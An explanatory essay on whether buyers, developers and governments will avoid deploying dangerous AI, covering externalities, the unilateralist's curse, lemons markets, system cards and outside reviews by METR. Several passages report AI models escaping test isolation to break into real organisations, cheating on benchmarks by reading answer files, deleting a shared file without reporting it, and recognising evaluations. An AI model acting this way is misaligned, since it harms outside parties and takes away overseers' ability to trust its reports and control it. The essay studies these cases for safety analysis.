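# Will people be able to choose safe AI systems over dangerous ones? Market and political pressures on deployment

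## Who decides which AI systems are used

Many people expect that dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems will not come into wide use, because people will choose not to deploy them. Deploying an AI system means putting it to real use, inside or outside the company that built it. On this view, users avoid products that threaten them, companies do not build what nobody will use, and governments answer to voters who want to stay alive. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), the research group AI Impacts considered the extreme case of an AI system with goals so malign that it endangered humanity's survival. One might think that almost nobody would have a motive to deploy such a system.

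AI Impacts rejects that reasoning. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on good decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. He also thinks that a company with responsible practices can lead its competitors to follow, because job candidates and customers notice those practices. On either view, a good deal depends on who makes the choices and when they make them.

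As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

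### What "dangerous" covers

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control over a system. These two call for different responses from a potential user, so it helps to count them separately, which makes four kinds of danger.

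Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud, blackmail, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 case in which researchers took a system that worked well for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

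Accidents are unintended harms from error, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose or a fault in code. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, though its work may look satisfactory. Slow social harm builds up from many uses that may each do little damage. Bengio and colleagues discuss effects on jobs and people's autonomy as harms of this kind.

These dangers fall on different people. An unreliable chatbot mostly hurts its own user, who can complain or switch to another. A chatbot that writes convincing scam messages serves its user well and harms other people. AI Impacts imagines a system that aggressively pursues coal mining. It makes money for the mining company in the short term, but if it gains enough resources and control to go on mining regardless, it later does terrible damage to the company's people and everybody else. Customer satisfaction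 is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, since it may be decent evidence about accidents but is close to none about misuse.

### The decisions that put a model into use

The first decision is whether and when to train a model, and it belongs to the developer, the organisation that does the training. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Customers and voters did not make this decision, and they would not have made it if Anthropic had gone ahead without a delay. A model can harm outsiders before it has any regular users. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal security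 test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Next, the developer's own staff use the model. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) stress that a system at this stage already performs tasks and generates value, so it is no longer in development. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They can also give a model permissions that no customer gets, such as access to the company's private code or the ability to start training runs. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code.

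*Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers will use the most advanced future ones inside their own companies first. Kwon and Casper call this internal use "upstream" of release. A model that writes code and designs experiments for its successor helps determine which products buyers will later see, and how soon. Buyers can't boycott a model while only its developer uses it, and voters can hardly oppose it if the public doesn't know it exists.

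METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that safety tests before sale suit products such as cars and toys, whose main risk is to the consumer. A car with bad brakes does little damage until somebody drives it, but an AI model with access to its developer's computers can do damage before it is released.

Developers sometimes catch such problems themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This gives the optimistic view some support, since no customer had to complain first, but OpenAI found the problems only after it had started using the model. Outsiders know about the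 episode because OpenAI published an account.

Outside organisations do check how AI companies use their models internally, but mostly on the companies' terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact that information. In April, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) still judged external oversight to be limited in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They wrote that developers should disclose the capabilities and uses of a model in internal use, the safeguards around it and who governs it. By mid-November, OpenAI had gone somewhat further with a pilot, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR and three other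 outside organisations assess models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

The law only partly covers developers' internal use of AI systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address it, but Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that neither defines "extensively", even though the duties depend on that word. Developers must file summaries of the risks, which officials cannot independently verify. Kwon and Casper also examined a federal bill under which enforcement would begin only when a company releases a system externally. They note for comparison that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

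Release means making a system available to people outside the company that built it. The developer makes this decision too, usually under a safety framework, which is its own published set of rules on which risks require which safeguards before training or deployment. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI set the threshold for that level, ran the evaluations and concluded that Astra was its first model to reach it.

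A decision to release a model can be reviewed inside the company. At OpenAI, a nonprofit oversees safety decisions through a committee that can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Employees have less power than the committee, and management does not have to act on their fears about unreleased models.

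Buyers can choose only among the AI systems that developers have decided to release. Several parties may share that choice. When a hospital adopts an assistant for reading scans, a software firm has picked the model inside the product, another company may host it, the hospital's managers have signed the contract, and a radiologist uses the result. The patient, who has the most to lose from an error, may never learn that a model was involved. People targeted by a scammer who uses an AI system have even less influence over which system is used.

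In principle, lawmakers can permit, restrict or forbid AI systems at any stage. In practice, as Kwon and Casper observe, most obligations take effect when a developer releases a system. The US federal government has so far relied on self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. The accord asks each company to check its models in four ways, which include bringing in an evaluator from outside and having an independent board committee watch over the work. President Trump called it "morally binding". It also refers vaguely to future laws, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only a start. Voters have some influence over what comes next, at least in the countries where the developers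 are based, but a model can reach users in many other countries whose legislatures had no part in the decision.

The last decision is whether to keep a system or withdraw it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, users can cancel, and a government may have the power to order a shutdown. No one can recall every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

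For any single model, these decisions form a chain, and one early refusal stops the model from going further. But there are several developers, and keeping all dangerous models out of use takes a refusal for every such model, from every developer able to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that where many groups could release something dangerous, the least cautious among them may determine the outcome for everyone, even if most of the others think the release unwise.

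### How sensible choices can go wrong

Economists have long studied situations in which people choose sensibly and the result is bad. Three ideas from that work are useful here.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make it. For example, someone who burns damp wood in a stove warms their own room but also sends smoke to their neighbours. Even a kind owner may burn more wood than the street's residents as a whole would want.

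Because of externalities, making an AI system safer can lead to a worse outcome, an effect that *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the "dangerous valley." Suppose, for illustration, that deploying a system brings benefits worth 10, all of which go to its developer and customers, who also bear one twentieth of any harm. If the expected harm is 400, their share is 20, which exceeds the benefit, so they don't deploy the system. If the developer's engineers then reduce the expected harm to 100, that share falls to 5 and the system is deployed, at a net loss to society of 90. Deployment benefits the developer and customers whenever the expected harm is below 200, but it benefits society as a whole only when the harm is below 10. The valley is the range between those two thresholds.

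The expectation that people will reject dangerous AI is most plausible for systems that would obviously ruin their owners, which will probably go unused. The same can't be assumed of a system that is moderately dangerous, mostly to others. The range of harmful systems that people would still choose to use depends on how much of the harm falls on those who decide. Liability law, reputation and conscience can all increase that share.

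A *collective action problem* is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A person who stands up at a concert sees better. If everyone stands, nobody sees better than when they were all seated, and standing is tiring, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Two AI developers who would both prefer to test for another three months can be in the same position if each expects to lose customers to the other by waiting.

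*Information asymmetry* means that a seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer does. For example, the owner of a used car may know that the engine has often overheated, which the buyer cannot tell by looking at the car. Kwon and Casper apply the term to regulators, who cannot reliably find out what systems a developer runs internally or what those systems can do.

### Four conditions for reliable choice

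In a market like the one for children's car seats, it is a good prediction that people will reject dangerous products. Parents can learn from crash tests which seats are bad, and they care a great deal about the child who will sit in one. They lose nothing if a neighbour buys a worse seat. If a defect appears later, they can return the seat and the manufacturer can recall the rest.

People can be expected to choose safe AI systems over dangerous ones if they can recognise the danger, have reason to avoid it, can refuse a dangerous system without a rival overtaking them, and can reverse the decision afterwards. The following sections test each condition for users, developers, armed forces and lawmakers, because a condition may hold for one group and fail for another.

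Information asymmetry threatens the first condition, because the developer is usually better placed than anyone else to recognise a danger. Even the developer's own tests can miss one, as OpenAI's experience in July shows. Externalities weaken the second condition, because someone choosing a system may see the danger clearly but have little to fear from it personally.

The third condition matters most to those who compete. A private user who declines a chatbot gives up some convenience, but a developer that declines to train or release a model may lose its place in the industry. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic still accepted the delay, so competition makes refusal harder but not impossible.

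Reversal is partly a remedy for failures of the other three. Someone who chose a system because they overlooked a danger, or gave in to pressure to keep pace with a competitor, can limit the damage if they can still withdraw it. Withdrawal helps a good deal with an unreliable chatbot, but much less once somebody has used a model to make a pathogen and released it.

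## Why people might deploy a system they believe is dangerous

People who recognise a danger may still lack a strong enough reason to avoid it. The AI Impacts page on incentives, written mainly by Katja Grace, argues this for an extreme case, in which someone with ordinary values deploys a system they believe could help end humanity.

Her argument starts with externalities. Almost all the harm from extinction falls on people other than the deployer, so a person acting for private gain will accept more risk than humanity as a whole would want. This can happen if the system benefits its user, the harm is uncertain or distant enough for the user to enjoy the benefit first, and the user doesn't value humanity's survival enormously more than everything else in their life.

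Grace gives two examples. In the first, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources move to systems like it. The client minds this, but one legal case makes almost no difference to humanity's loss of power, and using the AI lawyer saves $9,900.

In the second example, a person can deploy the largest model so far or try to have the project called off. They think that models above some size will threaten humanity's existence, and that there is a 1% chance this model is big enough. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career.

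A failure to coordinate can also lead people to deploy a system they believe is dangerous. If somebody else will deploy it anyway, refusing prevents little harm. When everyone expects the others to go ahead, even people who would have refused if the decision had been theirs alone have a reason to deploy it.

Grace thinks that such situations would be common if advanced AI threatened extinction. She writes that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes at least decades after the decisions that led to it, and that people usually care less about future strangers than about themselves now. If the catastrophe would come sooner, her argument is weaker, because the deployer would have less time to enjoy the gains.

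### The private and the social cost

The two costs can be far apart, as a rough calculation shows. The economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person.

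Suppose that a deployer can earn $1 million from a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. At the American figure of $10 million per life, the risk to the deployer's own life costs $100,000, so the deal looks worth taking to the deployer. The same risk to 8 billion people costs $800 trillion, or $80 trillion if the average life is valued at only a tenth of the American figure.

On these numbers, the deployer comes out ahead whenever the risk is below 10%. For humanity as a whole, a gain of $1 million is worth having only if the risk is below about one in 80 billion. (The 10% is not very realistic, since the method suits small risks and few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for $1 million.)

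A useful system would benefit other people as well. If it brought the world $1 trillion, the acceptable risk would rise to about one in 80,000. To make up for a 1% risk, it would have to be worth $100,000 to every person alive. Some people do expect that much from AI. According to *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones's models imply that people would accept an existential risk of 25% or more, instead of 4%, if AI cut mortality in half. Someone who believes this could deploy a system they consider very dangerous and think they were benefiting everyone.

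That reasoning leaves out the option of waiting. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could benefit or endanger people alive today. He thinks even entirely selfish people would probably do better to delay it by at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe.

The risk to society is large even if we give future generations no weight. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he models, without counting benefits to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A government has more reason than a company to consider this risk because it is responsible for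 a whole population, though not for people in other countries.

### One optimist among several developers

A bad outcome is possible even when nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which every member cares only about the common good, and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the value of the step and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some estimates are too high and others too low. Since one person is enough, the step is taken if the highest estimate is positive, and the highest estimate is usually too high. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that they could do little harm, when many other people could have done the same and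 had not.

If each of *N* developers has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a system safe, the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Even if each developer is right nine times out of ten, that chance is about 41% with five developers (1 − 0.9^5) and about 65% with ten.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the errors follow a normal distribution, and *p* depends on how bad the step really is. If the step's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four agents does is roughly 50%. At three standard deviations below zero, the chance is less than 1% even with five agents. The curse is therefore mostly a problem with systems whose harm is moderate or hard to see.

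The 41% figure also depends on the developers' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, either all would misjudge the system or none would. The chance that at least one deploys it would fall to 10%. But the chance that all five deploy it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 10%, and in that case no developer would be left to warn the others. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, because they use similar methods but have different staff and commercial interests.

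Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The developers could share their evidence, or each could demand a wider margin of safety because it may be the most optimistic of the group. They could also vote and follow the result. If each of five developers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe, a majority would wrongly approve it less than 1% of the time. Voting doesn't correct an error they all share, and it fails if one developer ignores the result.

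Bostrom and colleagues discuss an objection to deferring to the group, which is that it would presumably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, since most people with the same access would have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. Ellsberg's example is also weak support for a developer who acts alone, because people outside the group might well have voted for his leak, and it is less clear that they would vote to risk extinction.

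### Deployment in Carlsmith's argument

The incentive to deploy is a central part of one of the best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Carlsmith gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, with a rough personal probability for each.

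| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
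| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In late 2025, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology now being built destroys humanity's future, without the 2070 deadline of his earlier estimates.

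The AI agents of 2026 make the first two premises easier to accept than they were in 2021. Treating both as certain and keeping the other numbers the same gives a total of about 10%. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether dangerous systems will look good enough to deploy and whether people can stop them afterwards.

In Carlsmith's sense, people can have an incentive to build something dangerous without wanting the danger. If people want tables, and a carpenter can only make flammable ones, the carpenter has an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer fireproof ones. The same goes for a developer that can build useful AI but doesn't know how to make it safe.

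Carlsmith agrees with part of the optimistic view. If house-cleaning robots kept killing people's cats, he expects that companies would struggle to sell them and they would not become widespread. He worries about systems that behave well and prove very useful in tests. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines in exchange for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of both. In a pandemic, people would be under great pressure to use them. People who refused to use them for other purposes would lose elections and fall behind in business.

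### What might hold a deployer back

The prospect of dying themselves should deter deployers much more when death is likely and soon. The deployer in the worked example has already counted this risk, at $100,000. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares building a system that is almost certain to be fatal to eating sand. People around the world eat hardly any sand, without a treaty, because almost nobody stands to gain from it. Someone might still build such a system by mistake, but there would be no strong economic pressure to build it. A 1% risk of death would deter people less. Carlsmith points out that people have knowingly risked their lives for power, for their country and for scientific discovery.

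Many people also care about others, and even slight concern would deter them from deploying if they applied it consistently. A deployer who valued each stranger's life at two cents would turn down the $1 million, because a 1% risk of killing 8 billion people would be an expected loss of $1.6 million. But few people multiply their concern in this way. The person in Grace's second example treats humanity's future as one valuable thing, worth several careers at most. The behaviour of people who work on AI suggests that this example is realistic, since the median machine learning researcher in a survey Grace cites seemed to give AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity.

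Carlsmith himself joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, while writing that the company had a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment. He thought that working there might be the best way to make things go better, and that the company did more good than harm in expectation. He also wrote that salary and company shares could distort a person's judgement, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave.

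Concern about others can also lead developers to want restraint. In September 2026, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, but a worried developer can't bring that about alone.

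Liability and damage to reputation make deployers bear some of the cost of the harm they cause. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company around $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He also notes that drug companies compete fiercely but their safety standards haven't collapsed, possibly because of regulation, lawsuits and market forces. These are good reasons to expect companies to be cautious about harms they would survive and have to pay for. Liability and reputation give much less protection against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and no company could pay for a loss of that size.

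### "Someone else will do it"

People who care about others may still deploy a dangerous system if they believe someone else will deploy it anyway. Suppose the deployer who values strangers' lives at two cents each faces a 90% chance that a competitor will deploy the same system. Refusing would then reduce the risk to humanity by only a tenth of a percentage point. The deployer values that reduction at about $170,000, including the value of their own life, so they deploy the system for the $1 million.

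Carlsmith considers this the only viable kind of justification for trying to build superintelligence at present, though he adds that people often use it badly, for instance when they mainly want to be involved. It depends on a claim about what other people will do, which may be wrong. Grace argues that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces behind it are weaker than many assume. She guesses, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown. If so few people matter, each of them has some influence over what the others do.

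The belief that a rival will build a dangerous system anyway can also be self-fulfilling. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country therefore has a reason to rush if it expects the other to, even though both would be safer if neither did.

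Suppose that you value a surviving world led by your country at 100, one led by the other country at 60, a shared one at 80 and extinction at zero. Rushing first gives you an expected value of 50, whatever the other side was going to do. Holding back gives you 24 if the other side rushes and 72 if it also holds back. On these made-up values, holding back is the better choice as long as you think the other side is less than about 46% likely to rush. Two governments with identical interests could therefore both rush or both hold back, depending on what each has come to expect of the other. If each announces that the other will surely rush, the announcements may lead both to do so.

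This is more hopeful than a standard arms race, in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does. But it holds only if both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith warns that some may not, and that they would go ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. A developer facing such a rival would be right to say that someone else will do it.

Refusing to deploy a dangerous system can help even if a rival will deploy one anyway. A second deployment may add to the danger, since the two systems could fail in different ways. And if the rival is a year or two behind, refusing delays the danger by that long. Grace thinks such delays matter more than people assume, because safety research continues in the meantime and public opinion can change quickly.

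## Whether buyers can tell a safe system from a dangerous one

The people in Grace's examples know that their AI systems may be dangerous, but most buyers know less and rely on the developer's word, published tests and their own experience. If these don't show buyers which systems are safe, a developer who spends money on safety may never earn it back.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. Buyers can't tell which cars are "lemons" (cars that turn out to be defective after purchase), so they offer a price that suits a car of average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they don't sell. This lowers the average quality of the cars on the market, and buyers offer even less.

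Suppose firms can hire an AI agent to do their bookkeeping. A safe agent is worth $100 a month to a firm, while an unsafe one, which occasionally deletes records or pays a fake invoice, is worth $40. It costs a careful developer $80 a month to supply a safe agent, but a careless developer can supply an unsafe one for $30. If buyers could tell the two agents apart, the safe one might sell for $90, leaving the buyer and the careful developer each $10 better off.

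If buyers can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones and half of the agents are safe, they will pay at most $70, the average value of an agent to them. The careful developer then loses at least $10 a month on every customer, so it has to leave the market or cut its spending on safety. Once buyers realise that only unsafe agents are left, they will pay at most $40, and the careless developer can still make a profit at that price. Nobody can buy a safe agent, even though buyers and careful developers would both gain from a sale at the right price.

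An imperfect test can keep safe agents on this market. The careful developer needs $80 per agent to cover its costs, and buyers will pay that much if at least two thirds of the agents on offer are safe. Suppose that half of 100 agents are safe, and that a test passes every safe agent and catches half of the unsafe ones. Then 50 safe agents and 25 unsafe ones pass. Two thirds of the agents that passed are safe, so the careful developer breaks even. If the test caught fewer unsafe agents, the developer would lose money.

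Better information does much less to prevent harm to outsiders. If the agent's mistakes mostly hurt the firm's customers, an unsafe agent might be worth $95 to the firm. The careless developer could sell it for $50, and a selfish firm that knew all its faults would still prefer it to a safe agent at $90.

### Warranties, liability, reputation and certification

Economists usually suggest four remedies for hidden quality. One is a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product fails. In the bookkeeping example, a developer could charge $100 and promise to refund $70 if the agent proved unsafe. That promise would cost the careful developer nothing but wipe out the careless developer's profit, so the careless developer would do better to sell its agent openly as a cheap one.

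The warranty works only if the buyer can trace the failure. If firms trace one failure in ten back to the agent, the careless developer expects to pay $7 instead of $70, and earns $63 a month by passing its agent off as safe. The promised payment would have to exceed $600 to deter it. For harms that are even harder to trace, or large enough to bankrupt the developer, a promise large enough to deter it would not be believable.

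Liability has the same weakness, since a victim must prove which system caused the damage and the developer must be able to pay. Its advantage is that it can cover people who never bought anything. A client has a fair chance in court if an AI agent scrambles their accounts, but the victim of a scam message may not know which model wrote it.

Reputation should work better for AI than for used cars, because the leading developers are few and well known, and need customers to come back every month. But customers can't hold a failure against a developer until they see it. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a month will wait more than eight years, on average, to see it. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five releases by Google DeepMind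 and OpenAI between 10 and 18 November 2026.

In certification, an outsider inspects a product before anyone uses it. This suits rare and delayed harms best, because nobody has to be harmed before the danger is found. But it requires a test that reveals the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

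### What a buyer can find out today

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what faults they found. System cards can give buyers some warning of how a model might misbehave. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two traits of the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both traits, but a buyer who read them would have had little reason to expect the break-ins.

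A system card is hard to rely on because the seller writes it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a pass rate of nearly 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, without checking how many of the passes involved cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 frontier models on 23 challenges and audited every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they had looked up published solutions or read the answer from the test's files.

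Outside groups rate AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers on their safety policies and practices in its AI Safety Index. These grades may help investors or job candidates, but a buyer has to choose a particular model, and models from the same company can differ a great deal.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task in order to pass a check. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of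 runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has scored 20 models this way, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
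| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's test results give buyers useful information that no sales page would mention. The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be chance, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The results for the three Google models also show that a buyer can learn little from a company's name. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to a Ukrainian report on the results (InternetUA, 2026).

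The score is a limited measure of danger because it measures how often a model cheats, not how much harm the cheating does. It is also an average, so a model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 0.8%, the same as a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. A firm whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know which of the two models it was buying.

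The tracker's figures on misuse also need careful interpretation. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, people tried to talk 24 models into breaking their rules. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 26% chance of getting even the most resistant model to break its rules at least once.

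### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators with access to a developer's private information can examine its systems more thoroughly than a public tracker can. The best example so far is METR's work on Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

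In October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

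If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, its safety gives buyers little evidence about whether a more capable successor will be safe. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, about the risk that a model might automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. A buyer with only Anthropic's report would have had much weaker grounds for believing that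 the risk was very low.

In November, METR published a more thorough investigation, for which Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competition, which makes outside checks valuable, therefore also gives companies a reason to withhold the evidence they produce.

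Buyers are therefore trusting METR, and some people think they shouldn't. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no power that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with ties like that would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms are decent evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But they don't answer Gyges's point about power, because an evaluator that can only publish an opinion can't stop a model from going on sale.

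### How tests can mislead

A safety test gives a misleading sample of a model's behaviour if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Current models are much more capable and may well be better at this.

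A model can recognise a test without behaving better because of it, but an evaluator who sees good behaviour can't easily rule out that recognising the test caused it. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, in its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, was that this problem might make Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment weaker than it looked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among its limitations.

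Suppose a test in the bookkeeping market would catch 60% of unsafe agents, but half of them recognise the test and behave well. It then catches only 30%. Buyers will pay about $75 for an agent that has passed, and the careful developer loses money again.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error, it was on the real internet, and it got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which dated from January and came to light only in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which no customer could have done, and found no other cases as serious.

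Tests can easily miss rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a test of 250 runs has about a 78% chance of missing it. It takes around 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, and those runs have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model.

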